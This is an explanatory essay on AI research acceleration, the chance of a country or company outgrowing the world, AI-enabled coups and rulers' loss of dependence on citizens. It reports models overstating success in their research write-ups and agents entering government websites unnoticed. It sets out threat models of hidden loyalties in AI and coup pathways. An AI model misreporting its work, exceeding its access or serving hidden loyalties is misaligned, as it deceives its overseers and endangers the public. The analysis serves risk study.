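The loop can't run on its own until AI does nearly all the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress towards that point using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

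Models are weaker at tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

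OpenAI measures the work its researchers delegate to AI. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

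The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs, but failed at about 75 per cent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models.

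Researchers chose which tasks to give to agents, so these figures probably overstate how much of all research AI could do. The parts that AI can't do can also hold a project back. If AI did half of a project's work instantly and people still had to do the other half step by step, the project would go only twice as fast. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

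*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test that is closer to a complete research project. A model must invent a training method as good as one that people recently published and that it has never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their write-ups also overstated their success.

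InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention, and most researchers would presumably also fail to match a particular good paper on demand. Stronger models have come out since, but two of those Epoch AI tried already knew of the method, which made the comparison unfair. Still, the result suggests that completing many research tasks isn't the same as finding new ideas, and the feedback loop depends on both.

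### Whether AI has sped up AI progress

AI could speed up research considerably before it can do all of it. The closest outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

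METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability, where scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

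Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the increase in pace, and that it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the increase to AI. On a simple reading, AI help alone would have raised the pace by about 70 per cent.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The acceleration shows up more clearly when the data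 include unreleased models. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of notes on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's models show a similar change in late 2025, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

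METR accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about how much AI has added since. A new training method would raise the pace once, while a strong feedback loop would keep raising it, but a year of data is too little to distinguish the two explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also cautions that the measured acceleration is mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

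OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss show a sharper change. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

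Again, this change may be a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. Two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused compute would then have produced their gains all at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the change as two years of research coming together.

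Loss also isn't the same as ability. Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and explains that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broader indices of ability show no such break for OpenAI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that this mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers.

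None of these measurements gives a value for *r*. A large addition of AI labour would speed up research for a while even if *r* were only 0.7, and developers were adding chips throughout 2026. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore looks separately at three links in the loop:

- Better models add research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than it had seemed.
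- More labour adds to total research effort, even without more compute. Davidson thinks this link is slightly stronger than before, because Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. But compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace.
- More research effort produces better models. This link also looks a bit stronger.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way", and doesn't give a new figure for *r*. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Compute is the biggest uncertainty, because some algorithms may show their advantages only in very large training runs, and AI researchers can't replace those runs by thinking harder.

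### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A similar feedback loop could operate in a whole economy. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world through economic growth alone.

Ordinary exponential growth wouldn't do it. If two economies both double every 30 years, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. After AGI, however, a country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output and so more workers. The growth rate itself would then rise as the economy got bigger. Davidson represents this with the equation

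*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size and *k* is a constant. Suppose one economy starts with 60 per cent of world output and another with 40 per cent. When the first has doubled in size, it has 67 per cent. When it has grown tenfold it has 86 per cent, and when it has grown a hundredfold it has 98 per cent. With equal exponential growth, it would still have 60 per cent. Most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges.

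Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. To pull away, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

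No country makes everything it needs, and rebuilding the chip industry at home, for example, would be extremely expensive. But if output were doubling every year or faster, a country might accept a sharp temporary loss, or separate from its trading partners gradually.

Davidson takes more seriously the objection that other countries could imitate the leader. A country behind the frontier can copy technologies without inventing them, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. After AGI, American companies would also want to sell their AI's advice to places that already have factories and workers. If an American system showed a German manufacturer how to build better robots, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made American companies richer.

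That would take unusual determination and coordination. Davidson thinks the most likely version is a bloc of allies that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized control of a country might also attempt it. Members of a bloc would have to worry about being outgrown next, because once 51 of 100 equal partners had outgrown the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A single government could prevent such splits more easily than an alliance could.

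Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company had a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, while everyone else had $400 trillion. To overtake them in nine months, it would have to double its physical capital every month. Davidson estimates one doubling a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine years, even if everyone else's capital didn't grow. In a later note, Davidson considered the faster case more plausible, since AI at the end of a software explosion would be much better at designing machines than the first AGI. Even so, a government would have many reasons to intervene.

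### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead that would allow "complete world domination". Whether a front-runner gains one depends largely on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project six months ahead will have competitors at every stage if this transition takes ten years, but could complete it before anyone else begins if it takes a few weeks.

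The example with *r* = 2 falls between these extremes. After a year, the leader's software is eight times as good as that of a rival three months behind. If everyone else is at the rival's level, a leader with just over a ninth of the world's compute has more effective compute than all of them combined. To gain power from this advantage, the leader still has to keep its software to itself and turn its effective compute into economic or military strength before others can stop it.

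A rival that stole the leader's model could close the whole gap in software in a day. It would still run fewer copies if it had fewer chips, so theft would help a large state much more than a small company. In a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that theft would become much harder once AI did all the research. No human employees would know the secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit, and the leader's AI could defend its networks better than others could attack them. This is plausible for research that never leaves a data centre, but less so for products, because customers and competitors can take apart a robot or a chip.

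Physical production is also slow. A superintelligent system might design a better missile defence in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to find the materials, build the factories, and test and install the parts. Rivals already have nuclear weapons and could destroy the leader's cities even with 1 per cent of its output. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews fears that AI could track down submarines and mobile launchers or build a defence that no missile could get through. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even if a superintelligence led them.

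Fearon's argument is fairly convincing for attacks that need a lot of new hardware, but less reassuring about those that use mostly software, such as breaking into an enemy's command systems. Taking over one's own government from within would also need few new factories. For a company or faction with a brief lead, such a takeover may be an easier way to gain lasting power than outgrowing or defeating the rest of the world.

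The leader would also need to lock in its advantage before the lead disappeared. Davidson gives the example of a country that claims most of the solar system while it is ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so that country could stay dominant even after everyone else had caught up in technology. A leading company could instead buy most of the world's chips or persuade its government to restrict competitors.

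Rivals could respond by pooling their compute, demanding a share of the technology or, in the worst case, attacking first. A government could take control of a company within its borders. But rivals and governments would have to recognise the danger in time, and the early signs may be ambiguous. In the first table, the leader's software is about 1.7 times as good as the rival's at month four whether *r* is 1 or 2. The gap then stays the same if *r* is 1, but reaches a factor of eight before the end of the year if *r* is 2.

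## How a small group could seize a state

A small group that took over a government from within would gain an army, a tax system and legal authority without first having to outgrow or defeat any other country. In an AI-enabled coup, AI does work that would otherwise need many human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think the most likely perpetrators are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk.

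*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), a forum post about the study, calls the risk comparable in importance to AI seizing power for itself, but much more neglected. It adds that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI, then use that lead against other countries.

### Why coups have needed many people

A dictator can't personally patrol a city, collect taxes or keep the power stations running. Those jobs take many thousands of people, and any of them can refuse. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed a new German government. Senior civil servants wouldn't work for it, the central bank wouldn't give it money, and workers across the country went on strike. The government collapsed within days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite KGB troops wouldn't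 storm the Russian parliament, and that coup failed too.

A refusal can also alert the public. In October 1973, US President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency ten months later.

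Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some carried out by just a few battalions. Those battalions won because the rest of the army stayed out. Soldiers are more likely to stay out if they think the plotters have already won, so plotters try to make success look inevitable. In mature democracies, soldiers mostly expect each other to stay loyal to the constitution, and coups are rare.

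Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and warning others. If they decide independently, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6 per cent chance of avoiding a warning. A plot that needs ten has a 60 per cent chance, and one that needs three has an 86 per cent chance. People don't decide independently, since one brave officer can embolden a whole regiment, but a plotter who needs three accomplices is still much safer than one who needs 100.

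### How AI could take their place

Copies of one AI model have the same training, so, unlike human officials, they would probably all respond to a plotter's orders in the same way. If the model obeys one leader whatever the order, a government staffed by its copies could be much easier to misuse than one staffed by people. If the model reliably refuses illegal orders, that government could be much harder to misuse, because trying another copy won't help.

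Forethought doesn't expect AI staff to be blindly loyal to a leader by default, because legislators and the press would push for systems that follow the law. But leaders have reasons to want obedient staff even if they aren't planning a coup, and they already have the right to give many orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first if they conflict. In another, a company's managers decide that ethical limits would make an AI engineer less productive, so they leave them out, and it will do anything legal.

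A second danger is hidden loyalty. An AI system could appear to serve the institution that uses it while furthering someone else's interests. Researchers have already trained models to hide simple aims, but Forethought regards these examples as crude and easy to detect, and thinks it would currently be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. It worries about a later period, when AI does most AI research and few people can see how each new model was made. By then, ministries and armed forces might use the same company's model, so one compromised model could affect many institutions. Nobody knows whether better detection methods will arrive in time.

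The third danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Forethought estimated in 2025 that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of AI workers around the clock. A plotter would gain little if everyone had similar help, but the number of leading projects may fall, and access within each project may narrow. A company has good reason to keep a dangerous capability from the public and even from most of its own staff. OpenAI, for example, limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. A chief executive or a president could ask for an exemption from such limits, and employees might find it hard to refuse.

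It is uncertain how useful such access would be, and Forethought accepts that nobody knows how far AI will surpass people at political strategy. A brilliant adviser can't make an unpopular leader popular through intelligence alone. But AI has already outperformed skilled human persuaders in experiments, and a leader could also use it to find gaps in the constitution, work out which officials would object, and get obedient systems adopted. Exclusive access therefore makes the other two dangers worse.

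### The path for a head of government

A head of government starts with legal authority, a budget and formal command of the army. The table combines several of Forethought's scenarios into one sequence.

| What the leader does | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|
| Brings frontier AI development under government control, citing a foreign threat | The legislature, the courts, the AI companies |
| Replaces officials with AI that puts the leader's orders first | Officials who resign or go to the press, judges, suppliers whose contracts forbid it |
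| Uses AI to watch opponents, prosecute them selectively and plan election campaigns | Judges, regional governments, journalists, voters |
| Gets the army to adopt autonomous weapons that obey the leader even when an order is illegal | Senior officers, legislative committees, weapons testers |
| Declares an emergency and dissolves the legislature | The remaining human troops, crowds in the streets, any AI that refuses |

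Much of this could be legal, or at least arguably legal, until the last step. Governments have many powers that they rarely use because they don't have enough staff. For example, a tax authority that can audit only a few people a year could, with unlimited AI auditors, examine every donor to the opposition without needing a new law.

The officials and soldiers who might refuse to help a small group seize the state are the same people AI will have replaced by then, and each replacement may have looked like a sensible way to save money at the time. Some replacements matter more than others. Automating the electoral commission weakens the checks on a president far more than automating the office that issues fishing licences.

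A leader could also stop short of the final step. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which power becomes extremely concentrated without a coup. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the most generous benefits wins. Voters go along with this because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, slower loss of influence that requires no plot.

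### The path for a company leader

The chief executive of an AI company may have better AI than the government but has no troops, no territory and no right to give orders to the public. The company's staff are the first obstacle to seizing power. As long as the company needs human researchers, they can refuse to help, leak the plan or quit. Once AI does the research, the chief executive may need very few of them. A board could dismiss the chief executive, but not easily one who controls the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

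The company's lead would then have to grow. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that in a fast software feedback loop, a lead of a few months could leave every other AI system unable to defend against the leader's. People might have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" for protection from Claude. Before that point, rivals could pool their resources, and cloud companies could stop renting computing power to the company. Regulators could also require it to share its technology or stop training larger models.

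If the company sells its best AI to the state, the police and the army may come to depend on it. Cotra writes that if that AI put the company's wishes first, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government. Purchasing officials, independent auditors and competing suppliers could prevent this if they can test what the state is buying. The company might instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

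In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its research and then its physical work, raises trillions of dollars and builds vast numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons and takes power. By that stage only the armed forces could prevent it. But the government would have had a long time to act earlier, because factories are large, need electricity and take time to build. A state can shut off a data centre's power or arrest the person who runs it.

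Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, giving the executive branch a lot of control over what AI is trained to do. That would prevent a company leader from seizing power but make it possible for a head of government to do so.

An AI company and a head of government could also work together. The company would provide AI that the head of government may lack, and the head of government, who commands the agencies that could stop the company, would hold them back. Neither would then check the other, which is probably why one recent forecast ranks such an alliance among the most likely routes.

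### How likely it is

That forecast, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), was written under a pseudonym for Forethought's newsletter. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who gave those two assumptions together a 50 per cent chance would therefore put the chance of this outcome by these routes at about 12 per cent.

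Heads of government play a part in most of the 23 per cent. Two routes contribute more than any others: in one, an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, and in the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without the head of government appear to make up about 8 percentage points. nonplus attributes the lower number to the company's own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

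This isn't an estimate of the chance of a coup, because an autocrat whose country overtakes the rest of the world already holds power at home. It also isn't comparable with the Delphi panel's 18 per cent for power centralisation, which covered a shorter period and a wider range of harms.

The 23 per cent mixes nonplus's gut feelings about each route with the output of a simple model, whose inputs are also gut feelings, about smaller questions. Splitting a big question into smaller ones can expose a forgotten step, but it can't supply data that don't exist. Small changes in the inputs also change the result a lot. If a route has four steps that must all succeed, and each has a 50 per cent chance given the steps before it, the route has a 6 per cent chance. At 70 per cent each, it has a 24 per cent chance. Hardly anyone can reliably tell a 50 per cent chance from a 70 per cent one for events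 that have never happened.

These estimates have wide ranges, as nonplus acknowledges, and reflect one informed person's view that the risk is well above negligible but well below 50%. The ranking of heads of government above company leaders deserves more weight than the totals because anyone can examine the argument for it, which is that governments already have armies and legal authority and companies don't.

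### Reasons for doubt

Power is still widely spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that electoral democracies are home to more than two billion people, and that no single country's share of world output exceeds a quarter, while no company's reaches even 1 per cent. Anyone trying to seize power in a large democracy would also face an army that depends mostly on people to operate.

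Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, draws on experience as a US Army company commander responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. Steckler believes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of this equipment, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The American armed forces have over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of their equipment, which is kept under guard and offline. The Defense Department is also slow to replace equipment, and used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019.

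Steckler was writing about AI that acts against everyone's wishes, so only part of the argument applies to a coup led by people. The argument gives strong reason to doubt that a company could take over an army by hacking it. It is weaker against a president, who can order the army to replace its equipment and doesn't have to steal it. Replacing all of it would probably still take many years, but a few automated units near the capital might be enough for a coup if everyone else hesitated.

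Rival agencies are another obstacle. Many states divide force between an army, a national police and several intelligence services, partly so that none can seize power alone. Federal countries divide power further. American states run their own elections and have their own courts and police, so a president who controlled the federal government would still have to deal with 50 governors. Britain and France are much more centralised, so a plotter there would have fewer institutions to overcome. In any country, rivalry between agencies would offer less protection if they all relied on one AI supplier. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for advice, and plotters use it to tell them all at once that the coup has already succeeded.

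Crowds can stop a coup too. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens gathered outside, and legislators climbed fences to get in and voted the decree down within hours. Many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant to use force. Public resistance often works because soldiers don't want to shoot their neighbours, so it might not work against autonomous weapons. But AI could also help the public. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check what politicians claim against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise.

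Unreliable AI would endanger the plotters who used it. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator without the company noticing. A conspirator whose agents did something similar could easily end up in prison. Plotters would also have to worry that an AI that helped them take power might then take it from them. This deterrent disappears if AI becomes as reliable as intent alignment assumes, so it mainly delays the danger.

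Competition between suppliers also helps, because one company's systems can check another's and no single leader has all the best AI. But a head of government can choose the most obliging supplier. When Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models, other developers could still offer broader terms. Having several suppliers therefore protects well against hidden loyalties, but less well against a customer who openly asks for obedience.

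These doubts make a sudden military coup with AI look unlikely while people still operate most weapons. They are weaker reasons to think a leader would fail by working through the law for several years. Hadshar told Qureshi that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that it isn't clear they would work against AI. In the three months a court might take to strike down an order, an AI workforce could carry it out and prepare a dozen replacements.

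### Rules, shared access and audits

Forethought recommends rules on who may use government AI, and for what. Government systems shouldn't serve a political party's interests, and nobody should command enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could put different groups of weapons under different officers, or require several people to approve any large operation, with a court able to veto it. A more speculative rule would bar autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so human troops would have to handle any domestic uprising.

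An army that needs several signatures under these rules may lose to an enemy that needs only one, so commanders will want exceptions in wartime, when the danger of a coup may also be highest. A ban on domestic use wouldn't cover ordinary robots that someone could quickly convert into weapons, so Forethought wants oversight to depend on what machines can do, whatever their official purpose.

Sharing access would keep one branch of government from having much better AI than the others. Forethought wants strategic and legal abilities to be available to the public where possible, and otherwise at least to legislators from all major parties, auditors, company staff and boards. Hacking abilities should go first to people who defend important systems. Several public bodies should oversee weapons research, but the abilities should not spread widely. Cotra would go further and require companies to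 sell outsiders any model they use internally. That would narrow a company's lead, but it would also put dangerous abilities on the market. Legislators would also need enough compute to make good use of their access.

Auditors can look for hidden loyalties by examining a model and the data and code behind it. They need deep access and AI good enough to understand what they find, and a company far ahead of everyone else might be the only one with such AI. A single national project would make this problem worse, because no independent project could check it and every ministry would depend on the same systems. Forethought therefore opposes centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, such as theft by a foreign state.

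Current oversight in the United States is much weaker than this. On 29 September 2026, company executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish violations. A board may catch a rogue employee, but it is poorly placed to restrain a chief executive who chose its members.

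### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, it could also refuse illegal orders as they can. Forethought and Cotra both want developers to train AI to follow the law even when a company or a leader tells it not to. This is simple enough in an ordinary case, such as an AI clerk declining to delete valid votes. A constitutional crisis is harder, because the president and the courts may each claim that the law is on their side. The AI may also see only a small part of what is going on, so it may not recognise a coup in a series of tasks that each look routine.

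Somebody then has to decide how the AI should interpret its rules. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote them, that person gains enormous power. If it defers completely to a committee or a supreme court, that body could stage a coup itself. If it relies on its own reading, it might accept a loophole that no sensible judge would. Forethought has no complete solution but recommends testing models on as many strange and controversial cases as possible. Armies may not want such an AI. Today's military systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for obeying the law.

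Developers have started to write rules against AI helping people seize power. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It absolutely bans them from helping any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme military, economic or political control. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such takeovers have needed in the past, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is asked to judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to elections, courts and other checks, and whether the actor is open about its actions.

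A 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ruled out using the models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries that the company sets and subject to human oversight. Because the person whose intent a model serves might be the one seizing power, the document's protection against a coup depends almost entirely on those boundaries.

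Neither document can protect a country by itself. A model may not follow its rules reliably, and Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover some specialised models, which could include those an army uses. Anthropic also wants Claude to withdraw its help from a serious abuse of power without deceiving people, sabotaging their work or resisting retraining. This is reasonable because an AI that fought its overseers whenever it suspected a coup would be dangerous if it was wrong. But a leader who controls training could then respond to a refusal by training a more obedient model.

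To make that harder, Forethought wants developers to require several people's approval for access to models without safeguards, to split control of the training process, and to apply these limits even to their most senior executives. A determined leader might still remove the limits, but other people would have a chance to notice and object. Forethought also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards to get it. Even ambitious leaders have a reason to accept such limits now, while any of them could still become the victim of someone else's coup.

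## How rulers could stop depending on their citizens

A government can stop needing its citizens without a coup. Elections, courts and legislatures might all continue while the practical reasons for listening to ordinary people disappear. Two works from 2025 make this argument. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, compares states that would get their revenue from AI with states that get it from oil. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people to function.

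### What rulers need from people

Rulers need four things from the population: production (and the taxes on it), enforcement, information and consent.

Citizens have leverage over their rulers partly because they can stop working. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. In a simple textbook model, output is proportional to *L*^*a*, where *L* is the amount of labour and *a* is labour's share of income. If labour earns 60 per cent of income and nine out of ten workers go on strike, output falls by 75 per cent. If labour earns 5 per cent, the same strike reduces output by 11 per cent. A government could hardly survive the larger loss for a month, but it could probably withstand the smaller one for years.

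The model assumes that machines can partly replace any missing workers. If a few hundred electricians were the only people who could repair the power lines, they could still stop the whole economy, however little they earned in total. But the electricians would have that leverage, not the public, and the government would have a strong reason to automate their jobs next.

Governments tax the income that production generates. In 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If wages shrink and AI profits grow, that share should rise a lot. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching for budgets that start to look like Norway's, where oil brings in about 30 per cent of revenue, or Saudi Arabia's, where it brings in 75 per cent. A government that relies on this kind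 of revenue earns little from a better-educated population. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in schools to build a modern economy, which helped both countries become democracies about two generations later.

Enforcement depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. They also have parents, neighbours and children, so a government can't treat the rest of the population too badly without angering its own forces. Automating police work weakens this check even if the ruler only wants to save money. Enforcement also relies on most people paying their taxes and obeying the law without being forced to. A state that had to watch and compel everyone would run out of staff, but AI could supply as many watchers as the state had computing power for.

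Rulers need to know which policies are failing and who is angry. They have traditionally learned this from elections, newspapers, petitions, informers and their own officials, all of which give somebody a chance to complain. AI could instead collect this information from messages, cameras and payments.

People who accept a government need little watching, so governing with their consent takes less effort. AI could help a ruler manufacture consent through persuasion, or govern with less of it.

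AI would have to replace most of these contributions before rulers could stop depending on their citizens. A dictator with a fully automated economy but a human army would still have to keep the soldiers happy, and probably their families too.

### Why dependence produced rights

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain many extensions of the vote as concessions under threat of revolt. Suppose a ruling elite would lose $100 billion in a successful revolution, and the chance of one is 20 per cent. The elite is better off giving up anything less than $20 billion to prevent it. But people know that the elite could take its concessions back once the crowds go home. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one can't be trusted to keep it once it is stronger. Giving people the vote makes the promise more believable because they can use it to defend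 the deal later. If surveillance and armed drones cut the chance of a successful revolt to 1 per cent, the same elite would offer at most $1 billion and would have much less reason to offer the vote.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several colleagues developed selectorate theory, which is about how many supporters a leader needs to stay in office. A leader with $10 billion to spend who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $10 million. One who needs 5 million supporters can give each only $2,000, so it makes more sense to spend the money on roads, clinics and courts that benefit all of them. AI that takes over the work of generals, tax collectors and newspaper editors would reduce the number of people a leader has to please. On this theory, public services would get worse even if the leader's character stayed the same.

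*The Intelligence Curse* adds a much older example, the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have weapons made of it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to equip large armies of ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. The example comes from a study of how competition between states limits the kinds of society that can survive. A country that treats its people well may have to change if a harsher system makes its rivals stronger.

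Kulveit and colleagues rely on the same kind of pressure. A ministry that insists on human decisions falls behind one that doesn't, and companies that profit from automation use some of the profits to influence the law. People can lose influence this way even if nobody wants that result and every AI system does what its controller intends. In the milder version, they get richer as this happens, so the economic statistics look excellent throughout. In the harsher version, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

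*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If automation stalled while labour still earned 30 per cent of income, workers could still have leverage over their government, because in the textbook model a strike by nine in ten of them would halve output.

### What oil did to governments

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that get their money without relying much on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live off rent from a resource. The law article *The Resource State* (2017) describes a wide consensus that developing countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth, weaker democracy and worse government.

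Not all researchers agree. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over very long periods, instead of comparing oil-rich countries with others, and found no general tendency for resources to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm to democracy appears in recent decades, after many governments took control of oil income away from foreign companies in the 1970s. If they are right, the effect depends heavily on who receives the money. AI profits go to companies first, so a government has to tax the profits or take over the companies before it can live off the money.

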